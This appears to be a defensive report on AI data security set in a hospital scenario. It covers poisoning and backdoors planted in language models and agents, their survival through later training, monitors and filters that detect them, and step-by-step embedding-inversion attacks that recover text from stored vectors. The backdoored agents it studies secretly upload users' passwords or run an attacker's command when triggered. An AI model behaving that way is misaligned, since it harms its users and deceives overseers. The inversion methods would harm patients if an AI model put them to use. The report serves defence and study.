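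This matters when setting limits on contributors. If the supplier lets no one provide more than 1% of the fine-tuning examples, each person can contribute ten examples to a set of 1,000, but 1,000 examples to a set of 100,000, which could be enough for some quite harmful backdoors. A limit on the number of examples per person doesn't weaken in this way as the dataset grows.

The result also makes poisoning through comments look feasible. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the data would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Only about 6,300 of those would have comments, and the attacker could skip the rest. But the comments in that study averaged 38 words, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have much less effect than 250 documents.

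Anthropic argues that the attacker's main problem is getting a chosen web page past the crawler and the filters, rather than the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee that one page would enter the training set could simply make that page longer.

The experiment by Souly and colleagues also had a simple goal, since gibberish is easy to produce and easy to notice. The largest model had only 13 billion parameters. They didn't test whether 250 documents are enough to plant a convincing false dose, though readers could infer this from the introduction to Anand's (2026) feature for businesses, *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, which claims that fewer than 300 poisoned files can "mislead" a language model.

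### More harmful goals take more poison

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested backdoors in agents, where the planted behaviour is an action. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it. The agent works normally until the date on the computer reaches 2026. It then does what the user asks but also uploads the user's passwords and keys, without mentioning it in its reply. The finished backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

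The researchers varied the number of poisoned and clean examples across 161 training runs. As in the 2025 study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached their 90% threshold for success, even when those examples made up almost half the training set. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

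An attacker who wanted to stay hidden also had to limit the share of poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 backdoored models uploaded data in more than 2% of requests when the trigger was absent, compared with 5 of 36 when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) planted a backdoor much earlier, in the web text used for pretraining. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant anything there. When triggered, the agent produced a command to download and run the attacker's program.

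The researchers gave the agent each request 32 times and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 13% of requests for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. This scoring favours the attacker, since an 8% chance of success on each independent attempt would produce the 93% figure. The result is still serious because an agent may handle thousands of requests and the attacker needs only one success.

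The successful documents stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update. When the documents instead showed sample conversations with the backdoored agent, the attack succeeded on only 3% of requests with the largest model.

This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish experiment. With 2,500 documents and a different trigger, an unusual string of characters, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time in a single run. That trigger was also weaker than the original one at the full amount, succeeding 20% of the time in the matching run. The study therefore gives no reason to think that 250 documents would be enough for a goal like this. It also doesn't show what happens in much larger models, since its largest model was smaller than the largest in the 2025 study.

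### False medical claims

Poisoning can also teach a model false medical claims, which may worry a hospital more than triggers. Alber and colleagues (2025) tested this by making medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A hospital could not have detected the poisoning from those scores.

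Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of the items it flagged were harmful. It is useful for settled medical facts, but someone would have to add new facts, such as the pharmacist's dose limit, to the graph.

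### Does poison survive later training?

Developers often hope that later training stages will remove bad behaviour planted earlier. The evidence is mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) followed agent backdoors through clean fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. The table sets one of its results beside four others:

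| Source | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German | Answering German questions in English | Success fell to almost zero in one model and below 30% in another |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Complying with harmful requests | Preference training | The trigger stopped working |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | An agent backdoor, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Success fell from 100% to 40%, then stood at 44% |
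| Graf and colleagues | Favouring one company over its rival, 1.3 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | The shift shrank from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points |
| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's command, 4 billion parameters | Fine-tuning, preference training, then reinforcement learning | Success was 92% after fine-tuning and 93% at the end |

Clean training seems to remove a planted behaviour best when it teaches the opposite behaviour. Souly and colleagues' clean examples did this, but a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't write such examples on purpose. Hu and colleagues suggest their backdoor survived because training the agent to use tools never corrected the false rule it had learned.

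An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later training on clean data. In the same study of agent backdoors, one designed this way still worked 81% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model after all the clean training, compared with 44% for the ordinary version.

The effect of model size is unclear. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, however, found that the backdoor was strongest in the largest model. The first study measured a slight preference and the second a response to a specific trigger, so both results could be correct. Neither can be safely extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger.

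Earlier work found that the attacker's goal also affects how well poisoning lasts. The TrojAI report summarises *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. Attacks aimed at producing gibberish, instilling false beliefs or leaking prompts measurably survived later training. A backdoor for bypassing safety rules lasted less well.

### Campaigns to poison AI

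Some people now poison training data openly as a protest. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, gives website owners links they can hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' crawlers to computer code with logic errors and other bugs. In Landymore (2026), *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the organisers say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", but the article doesn't report that they have damaged any.

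A Reddit group about data poisoning had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). As its example of success, the article cites a DuckDuckGo search summary that said Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can pick up a false post from the live web, so this doesn't show that anyone changed a trained model.

The 250-document result is of little use to these campaigns. The models in that experiment still wrote normally without the trigger, whereas Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general. That probably takes much more data, and a developer who noticed a drop in quality could look for the cause.

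### Vetting sources

The easiest defence is to accept data from fewer places. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments from web pages, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page over time to find recently added text. A hospital can apply similar rules to its case summaries by requiring a named author for each one and a second person's approval for any that mention a dose.

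Holding data for a while before training on it also helps. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if Wikipedia held each snapshot for five minutes before making it final, editors would have time to undo 50% of the edits they eventually revert. Holding it for a day would raise that to 90%. The hospital could likewise hold new summaries for a month before the supplier trains on them. This would give doctors time to notice errors, though only in summaries that someone reads.

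### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. If a data manager publishes h = H(x) for a dataset x, anyone who later receives a copy x′ can compute H(x′) and compare it with h. A match proves, for practical purposes, that the copy is identical to the file the manager hashed, but not that the file was free of poisoned data.

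A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed. Suppose the secretary files a false case summary on Monday, the data manager hashes the training set on Tuesday, and the supplier checks the set against that hash on Wednesday. The hashes match, so the supplier trains on the false summary. If an intruder instead alters a summary on Tuesday night, the hashes differ and the supplier can stop before training.

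Real datasets show how easily hash protection can fail. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000. If an attacker had bought those domains and replaced the images before the maintainers collected them, the hashes would have matched the attacker's versions. An early release of LAION-5B had hashes of the web addresses and captions but not of the images, so it offered no protection against split-view poisoning. Two older datasets included suitable hashes, but most of the popular download programs did not check them.

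Strict hash checking also discards good data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 image dataset with what was online in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still available, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress images, which changes the hashes just as an attack would. A hospital's text files change less often, so hash checking should discard much less of its good data.

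### Signatures and provenance logs

A hash stored beside the data is weak protection, because an intruder who can change the data may be able to replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this. The data manager signs the hash with a private key, and the supplier checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file. It doesn't prove that the manager read the file, or that nobody had stolen the key.

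A signature on the finished dataset also can't show who contributed each example. For that, the hospital needs a provenance log that records every addition, change and approval. To make the log hard to alter, each entry can include the hash of the one before:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. An intruder with full control of the log could recompute them all, so the hospital should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside, such as the supplier. If anyone then rewrote older entries, the log would no longer match the hash held outside.

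The log doesn't stop the secretary from filing a false summary, but once someone discovers it, staff can use the log to find every model trained on it.

### Filtering the text

A filter has to catch nearly all the poison to be useful when a small number of documents is enough. If an attack needs 250 documents and a filter removes a share r of the poison, the attacker must plant

N = 250 / (1 − r)

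A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must place from 250 to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. This makes the attack much harder if each document has to be placed by hand, but less so if software can post them. The filter must also avoid removing clean text. In a corpus of 150 million documents, a false-alarm rate of 1% would remove about 1.5 million clean ones.

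As in a retrieval corpus, gibberish is easier to filter out than fluent text such as Hu and colleagues' poison. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting the training text instead, to remove unusual triggers while keeping the meaning. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on several kinds of poison. It removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. A faithful rewrite preserves factual errors, such as a wrong dose in a case summary.

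### Searching for a backdoor

A developer can also test the finished model, but ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. A developer can't feasibly try every possible trigger either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences alone.

Pallakonda and colleagues found a more practical approach. When they made their backdoored model choose words more randomly, it sometimes uploaded data without the trigger, on about 1.3% of requests at one setting. If requests are independent, a tester who sends 300 has a 98% chance of seeing at least one such upload. Extra training by the attacker halved that rate to about 0.7%, which lowers the tester's chance to 86%. The tester still needs a program that detects suspicious actions.

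They also tested a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. But all the malicious uploads used the same command, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would catch other attacks. It also wouldn't help if the backdoor made a model give a false dose in an ordinary answer, since there would be no action to block.

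### Retraining

A team that finds poison can continue training on clean data, which sometimes makes the backdoor fade. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. But the agent backdoors above survived thousands of clean examples, and a team that doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the backdoor is gone.

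As with the patient's memo, retraining without the bad examples is more reliable. If the poison was in the hospital's past cases, the supplier can retrain from the model it started with, provided it kept a copy and the provenance log shows which examples to leave out. If the poison was in the web text, only the company that pretrained the model can retrain without it, and it may have to repeat most of the training.

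## How much text can be recovered from stored embeddings?

Unlike poisoning, embedding inversion requires only a copy of some vectors. With the right software, an attacker can turn the vector of a short passage back into most or all of its words. Staff may wrongly assume that the hospital's vector index is safe to share because it stores the pharmacist's memo as a few long lists of decimals.

### Why a vector can preserve wording

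Developers train an embedding model to place texts with similar meanings close together. This training puts little pressure on the model to discard the exact wording, and a vector has plenty of room for it. A vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each holds 24,576 bits, while a passage of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs at most 480 bits.

The embedding model always gives the same text the same vector, and it usually gives two versions of a sentence slightly different ones. This suggests that vectors hold some information about wording, which their spare capacity alone doesn't prove. The differences are too small to matter much for search, but an attacker can use them to check a guess at the original text.

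The embedding of a nearly correct guess lies close to the target embedding, so an attacker trying to recover the text can see which guesses are getting better. This doesn't work with a cryptographic hash, because one wrong character changes the hash completely.

### How vec2text works

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built an attack called vec2text on this idea. The attacker has a stolen vector e and can send any text x to the embedding model φ and see the resulting vector φ(x). The aim is to find the text whose vector best matches the stolen one:

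x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e)

There are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible passages of 32 tokens, so the attacker can't try them all. Instead, the attacker embeds millions of public texts and uses them to train two language models. One learns to write a text from its vector. The other, the corrector, learns to turn the first model's flawed guesses into the true texts. The attack then works like this:

1. The first model writes a guess from the stolen vector.
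2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets its vector.
3. The corrector receives the stolen vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the main test. A more thorough version follows several guesses at once and keeps those whose vectors are closest to the target.

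In one example, the stolen vector encodes a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The first guess already has the right name and profession, and the corrections fix the details:

| Round | Similarity to the stolen vector | Date and place of birth in the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974, Erlangen |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954, Egeland |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954, Ebingen |
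| 4 | 1.00 | The same, with the original's comma after "August" |

Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open model. The first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correcting a single guess recovered 41% of the passages exactly, and following several guesses at once raised this to 92%. Re-embedding the guesses was essential. In a separate comparison, a corrector given the guesses' embeddings got 52% exactly right, compared with 4% for one without them.

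The attack also requires little computing time or money. Training the slowest model took about two days on four graphics processors (GPUs), and Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding 5 million documents with OpenAI's service at $35.

### Clinical notes and a second look

In the same study, Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. The original names had been removed, so they used a version in which other researchers had inserted fake ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. Although vec2text was trained on Wikipedia rather than medical text, it recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names.

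Many of the other reconstructions were close. In one, the patient's surname changed from Arntson to Arpson, but the text still described an infant on a breathing tube. The attack was least accurate on detailed medical terms such as "hypoxic". It tends to recover words more accurately when they are common in its training data, so a rare surname may be somewhat safer than a common one.

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiments of Morris and colleagues with the published inversion models. They recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, slightly more than the original 92%. For OpenAI's older model text-embedding-ada-002, they recovered 5%, compared with the 61% originally reported. Morris and colleagues had never released the inversion model for that test, so Seputis and Langerak had to use one built for longer texts.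 Their result therefore neither confirms nor disproves the 61% figure.

Vec2text also recovered some leaked passwords, even though passwords have little meaning for an embedding model to encode. From ada-002 embeddings, it recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. Each embedding encoded only a password, so a password in the middle of a long memo would be harder to recover.

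### Newer commercial models

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on GTR-base and two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They used 800 texts in each of five categories. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of "Mrs Hale had a severe reaction to the drug on ward four last week." They allowed at most five corrections and followed only one guess at a time, so their attack was much lighter than the one that reached 92%.

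The table shows how often the reconstruction matched the original, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
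| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Elaasar and Lopes trained a separate pair of inversion models for each embedding model, using 8.8 million web passages. Training took 32 to 62 hours per embedding model on five Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada GPUs, an expense that a university or criminal group can afford.

The 47.4% figure may partly reflect guessing. The health-related texts are requests that people might type into a chatbot, not patient records, and were chosen because they contain words such as "symptom" or "hospital". Many may share stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model could guess without much help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack with a wrong vector or without one, so we can't tell how much of the text came from guessing.

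The researchers also trained each inversion model only once. With 800 texts, sampling error alone could move the 47.4% by about 3.5 percentage points either way, and a second training run could shift it further. The study doesn't report how often names or numbers were recovered, and the three embedding models might rank differently under another attack.

For the hospital, the result applies more to doctors' questions than to memos, because a question typed into the assistant is often a single sentence about a health topic, much like the texts in this test. If the software logs question vectors, they may be the easiest in the system to invert.

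### What the attacker needs

Vec2text requires access to the embedding model, which is easy to get if the hospital uses a commercial one. The attacker can open an account with the same provider and create millions of text–vector pairs from public text. The hospital won't see any of these queries. Later attacks require less access.

ALGEN, from Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, works from a small number of leaked pairs. The hospital's index might supply them if it stores file names beside the vectors, because the attacker could match the public drug guidelines to their vectors. The attacker trains a program to turn vectors from the attacker's own embedding model into text. It then remains to convert the hospital's vectors into that model's format. If vᵢ is the hospital's vector for a known text and aᵢ is the attacker's vector for the same text, the attacker looks for the matrix W that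 minimises

Σ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

This is ordinary least squares, so a computer can solve it in one step. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN's attack on embeddings from two OpenAI models scored about 41 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a reconstruction shares with the original in the same order. Chen and colleagues say that one leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack. The evidence for this is thin, since the score with one pair was about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors.

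An earlier attack, *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), also uses leaked pairs without querying the embedding model, but it needs about 8,000 of them.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no leaked pairs and no training in advance. A language model proposes next words, and the attacker embeds these candidates with a local model. The attacker then sends a few of them to the real embedding model and uses the replies to improve a conversion matrix like ALGEN's. The attack extends the best candidates by another word and repeats the process. The published settings imply about 350 queries for a 32-token text.

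Against text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored about 26 on ROUGE-L for both web passages and medical abstracts, while vec2text scored between 8 and 9. But Kim and colleagues trained vec2text on only 1,000 pairs instead of the usual millions. An attacker who can query the embedding model freely would probably do better with a fully trained vec2text. Zero2Text is more useful when queries are limited or the subject of the stolen texts is unknown.

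*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that does not re-embed guesses while it runs, so limiting queries during the attack would not stop it.

The least demanding attack is vec2vec, introduced in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for an attacker who has a large set of stolen vectors but doesn't know which model made them. It relies on different embedding models arranging meanings in similar patterns. If two models both place "aspirin" near "ibuprofen" and far from "car park", the attacker can try to line up the two patterns without knowing what any stolen vector stands for.

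The attacker trains a translator network to convert stolen vectors into the format of a known model. The attacker also trains a second network to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and trains the translator to produce vectors that the second network classifies as genuine. Training also favours translations that preserve the distances between vectors and that return each vector to its starting point when it is translated back. The attacker can then run an existing inversion method on the translated vectors.

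Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 company emails. For the best pair of embedding models, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed some of the information in 80% of the emails. The researchers also used translated vectors of patient records to pick the ten most likely matches from 2,673 disease descriptions. Across 14 pairings of embedding models from different families, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records. In two of those pairings, translation did no better than using the stolen vectors unchanged.

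| Attack | Access to the embedding model | Leaked text–vector pairs | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | Yes | None, because the attacker can make millions by querying | Days of training on several GPUs |
| ALGEN | No, if pairs have leaked | Up to 1,000 | Another embedding model and public text |
| Zero2Text | Yes, during the attack | None | A language model and another embedding model |
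| Vec2vec | No | None | Tens of thousands of stolen vectors and another embedding model |

*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) states that all inversion attacks require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. This is true of the six attacks it compares, but the comparison omits vec2vec, which needs neither. The claim may still hold for recovering a text word for word, since vec2vec's outputs give names and topics rather than whole sentences. The paper also lists ALGEN as needing only leaked embeddings, although ALGEN needs the matching texts too.

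Vec2vec needs a lot of vectors. In one test, 50,000 stolen vectors worked almost as well as a million, but with 10,000 the translator matched only 1% of vectors to the correct counterpart. A hospital with 6,000 memos of eight chunks each has 48,000 vectors, so an attacker would need nearly the whole index. The tests also favoured the attacker, because the training texts for both embedding models came from the same collection. A real attacker would have to find public text that resembles the hospital's memos.

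### Hiding the name of the model

Even if the most accurate attacks need the right embedding model, keeping the hospital's choice secret may not prevent them. Raelijohn and colleagues show that an outsider may be able to identify the model by asking the system questions, seeing which documents come back, and running the same questions through a list of candidate models. The attacker rules out any candidate that retrieves a different set of documents. With 13 open models, a few randomly chosen questions were usually enough, and even strings of random letters worked.

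This attacker needs a copy of the document collection and a list of candidates that includes the right model. The hospital's private memos make the attack harder, but the attacker could ask questions that only the public guidelines answer. The hospital could hide the retrieved passages from users, but then doctors couldn't check an answer against its source. It could also return only passages above a minimum similarity. A threshold of 0.6 reduced the number of questions that identified the model from 1,249 to 194, but for one embedding model it also cut the share of relevant documents found from 54% to 2%.

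### Why recovery falls with length

Longer texts are harder to recover because a vector has the same number of entries whether it encodes a sentence or a page. A 768-entry vector has 24 entries per token for a 32-token passage but fewer than three for a 300-token passage. Exact recovery also becomes less likely as texts get longer because every token has to be right. If an attack gets each token right 99% of the time, independently, it recovers 72% of 32-token texts exactly but only 5% of 300-token texts.

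Morris and colleagues found that exact recovery from ada-002 embeddings fell from 61% for texts of 32 tokens to 8% for texts of about 81. But a word-overlap score fell only from 96 to 84 out of 100, so the longer reconstructions still contained most of the original words.

Part of the decline comes from how researchers trained the attacks. Seputis and Langerak found that each inversion model did best on texts of the length it had trained on, and published vec2text models stop at 128 tokens. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe clinical trials from the vectors of their abstracts, which averaged 304 tokens. The embeddings of the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to those of the originals, compared with 0.77 for a vec2text model they had trained on the same abstracts and 0.70 for the published one.

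A text on the right subject can score well on that measure even if its numbers are wrong, so the measure doesn't show that anyone can recover a 300-token memo word for word. It does suggest that an attacker could learn what the memo is about.

The way the hospital divides its documents therefore affects how much text an attacker could recover. Small chunks are easier to invert than large ones. If the software generates hypothetical questions for each chunk, as one system described earlier does, the vectors of those short questions may reveal facts that an attacker couldn't recover from the chunk's own vector. Indexes of scanned pages often store many vectors for each page rather than one, and *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) extends inversion to these indexes.

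### Why a name can leak when the sentence doesn't

Vec2text could recover 89% of the full names in the clinical notes but only 26% of the notes exactly, because an exact match requires every word to be right. A first name and a surname may still be enough to identify a patient. If a memo describes a patient's reaction to a drug, the harm is done once the attacker knows the patient and the drug, even if the rest is garbled.

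An attacker may be able to learn a diagnosis without reconstructing any text. In the two-number example at the start, the chunk about the patient's reaction had the vector (0, 5). An attacker with that vector can embed a list of possible conditions and see which is closest to it. If "allergic reaction" has the vector (1, 5) and "broken leg" has (5, 1), their similarities to the stolen vector are 0.98 and 0.20, so the attacker concludes that the chunk is about an allergy. Jha and colleagues used the same method for their list of diseases.

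ALGEN recovers some kinds of detail better than others. Chen and colleagues compared the names, places and numbers in its reconstructions with those in the originals, using a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and invented items. For ada-002, organisations scored 34, dates 14 and plain numbers 15. This suggests that an attacker with a few leaked pairs is more likely to learn which company made a drug than the dose a patient received.

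### How vectors get out

Many systems store each chunk's text beside its vector, because the software must copy the text into the prompt. A thief who takes such a database can read the text directly. Inversion matters when the vectors are held somewhere without the text.

Morris and colleagues describe databases, hosted by a supplier, that receive only the customer's vectors. The supplier returns the position of the closest match, and the customer looks up the text on its own systems. A hospital may choose this arrangement for privacy, but a dishonest employee of the supplier, or anyone who breaks in, could invert the vectors to recover text.

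Chen and colleagues outline three other routes. A user could abuse a programming interface that returns vectors, an attacker could intercept traffic between an AI agent and the database, or someone inside the organisation could configure the database so that outsiders can read it. The hospital should also list backups, caches, logs and the test copies that engineers make when they tune the search.

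Deleting a vector may not erase it from storage. Many vector databases use a graph called HNSW that links each vector to some of its neighbours so that searches can skip most comparisons. Erasing a vector would break those links, so the software may mark it as deleted and leave it out of results. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that such soft-deleted embeddings can still be reconstructed. If the pharmacist deletes the memo that names a patient, staff should check that the database has physically erased the memo's vectors, which may require rebuilding the index. They should also remove the vectors from old backups.

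The recovery rates above all come from experiments on vectors the researchers had computed themselves. The rates show what a thief could read, but the hospital can't use them to estimate how likely a theft is.

### Adding noise

The hospital could add a small random number to every entry of a stored vector. Morris and colleagues tested this with noise drawn from a normal distribution and multiplied by a factor λ:

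stored vector = φ(x) + λ × noise

They measured search quality with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a search ranks relevant documents in its top ten. At λ = 0.01, the average score across their test collections fell by only 2%, from 0.302 to 0.296. Vec2text's score on BLEU, a measure of matching word sequences, fell to 13% of its original value. At λ = 0.1, search stopped working almost completely. (Their discussion says that this level preserves search, but their full results contradict it.)

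The collapse is sudden because the noise quickly becomes longer than the vector itself. For a vector of length 1 with 768 entries, noise at λ = 0.01 has a total length of about 0.28, so the vector still points in nearly the same direction. At λ = 0.1, the noise has a length of about 2.8 and largely determines the direction. The useful range is narrow, and the hospital would have to find it by testing its own collection.

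The vec2text models in this test had trained on vectors without noise. An attacker who knows about the defence can prepare for it, and Chen and colleagues tried something close to this by fitting ALGEN's conversion matrix to protected vectors. The table gives their results for ada-002 on one collection of sentences. They measured usefulness by how well a program could sort sentence pairs into three classes, so the figures don't show the effect on search:

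| Protection | ALGEN's ROUGE-L score | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 74.5% |
| Noise, λ = 0.01 | 35.6 | 67.0% |
| Noise, λ = 0.05 | 20.6 | 49.5% |
| Secret order of the entries | 33.9 | 72.0% |
| Secret linear transformation | 31.7 | 64.5% |
| Local differential privacy | 10.9–13.1 | Close to no protection at the weakest setting |
| Random vectors, for comparison | 12.4 | 40.5% |

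The noise level that nearly stopped vec2text barely affected ALGEN, although ALGEN's reconstructions were less accurate to begin with. Noise that did stop ALGEN also made the embeddings much less useful.

The hospital should also add the noise only once per vector. If it adds fresh noise to every backup, an attacker with four copies can average them and halve the noise.

Local differential privacy adds noise to each vector in a way that gives a mathematical guarantee. Chen and colleagues count it among the defences that failed, because the ALGEN attack kept more than a quarter of its original score. But random vectors scored just as well, so by their own figures the defence reduced the attack to guesswork. Surprisingly, the noisy vectors were still good for classification, and someone should repeat the test before a hospital relies on this defence. Kim and colleagues also report that differential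 privacy does not effectively protect against the Zero2Text attack.

### Storing less precise numbers

Databases often round the entries of a vector to save space. Seputis and Langerak rounded them from 32 bits to 8 and ran vec2text on five collections. The search score fell by at most 0.005 on any collection. Vec2text's BLEU scores fell from between 36 and 63 to between 16 and 27.

Rounding to 8 bits may not protect the text for long. Seputis and Langerak used inversion models trained on unrounded vectors, and an attacker could train new ones on rounded vectors. The rounded vectors probably still contain enough information to recover the text, since 768 entries of 8 bits hold 6,144 bits, far more than a 32-token text needs. Rounding a typical vector of this size also changes each entry by less than about 0.001, much less than the noise in the previous test. The hospital can reasonably round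 its vectors to save space, but it shouldn't list rounding as a main control.

### Secret transformations

The hospital could also change all the vectors in a way that only it knows, most simply by multiplying every vector by the same secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that this multiplication has no effect in practice, because an attacker can divide each vector by its length. Multiplying (4, 3) by 7 gives (28, 21), and dividing either vector by its length gives (0.8, 0.6).

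A secret rotation is harder to undo and does not reduce search quality, as long as the hospital rotates the questions in the same way. In the two-number example, the doctor's question (4, 3) and the dose limit (3, 4) have a similarity of 0.96. A quarter turn changes them to (−3, 4) and (−4, 3), and their similarity is still 0.96.

But ALGEN's matrix W can account for any linear transformation, including a rotation. An attacker with leaked pairs therefore learns to undo the rotation and convert the vectors in the same step. In general, 768 independent pairs determine a linear transformation of 768 entries exactly. Reordering the entries is a special case of a rotation or reflection, which is why it had so little effect in the table above. An attacker without pairs could still try vec2vec, because a rotated index is just another unknown arrangement of the same meanings.

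A secret transformation can stop an attacker who steals a few vectors and knows no matching texts, but the hospital must keep the key secret. If the key leaks, anyone with an old copy of the index can undo the transformation, and the hospital can't recall those copies.

### Encryption and access control

Encryption at rest scrambles the files on disk with a key. It doesn't affect search quality, because the database decrypts the vectors before comparing them. A thief who takes a disk or a backup gets nothing useful without the key. But an intruder with a working database account, for example through a stolen password, gets decrypted vectors, just as the hospital's own software does.

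Encryption in use is meant to close that gap. With homomorphic encryption, a server can do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted similarity score that only the hospital can read. In principle the ranking stays nearly the same, but the calculations are far slower. Searching a large index quickly also requires skipping most comparisons, which is difficult when the server can't see which vectors are close. Alternatively, the server can decrypt vectors only inside a protected part of its processor. This is faster, but the hospital must trust the hardware maker.

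When a supplier offers encrypted vectors that work at full speed in an ordinary database, the hospital should ask how the database ranks them. If it compares the encrypted vectors directly, the encryption must preserve at least some of the distances between the original vectors. An attacker may be able to exploit those distances, as with vectors protected by a secret rotation.

Access control also works against new inversion methods. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings in the same way as the raw text, and Elaasar and Lopes say that embeddings should have the same access rules and retention periods as their source text. In the hospital, a contractor who isn't allowed to read the memos shouldn't have access to the memos' vectors either. The assistant's programming interface should return passages or answers but never vectors, and the database should raise an alarm when one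 account reads thousands of vectors outside any search.

The hospital can also remove the patient's name from the memo before embedding it, so that no attack can recover the name from the vector. The doctor can still find the dose limit, but a search for the patient's name will no longer find the memo. The vector still encodes the drug and the reaction, which might be enough to identify the patient in a small hospital.

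## Can an outsider tell whether a record is in the data?

An attacker who already has a copy of a record may only want to know whether it is in a training set or retrieval corpus, and can sometimes find out by querying the system. This attack, called membership inference, reveals nothing else, so the harm it can do depends on what the dataset is.

### When membership is the secret

Membership is sensitive when it reveals something private about a person, as in the study of rare-disease patients described earlier. Revealing who is in a police file of informants is even more dangerous. Suppose a gang knows that one of its ten members is an informant, and it has a sample of each member's writing. If a model trained on the file lets the gang recognise the informant's text, that person may be killed. The gang could also identify the informant by ruling out the other nine.

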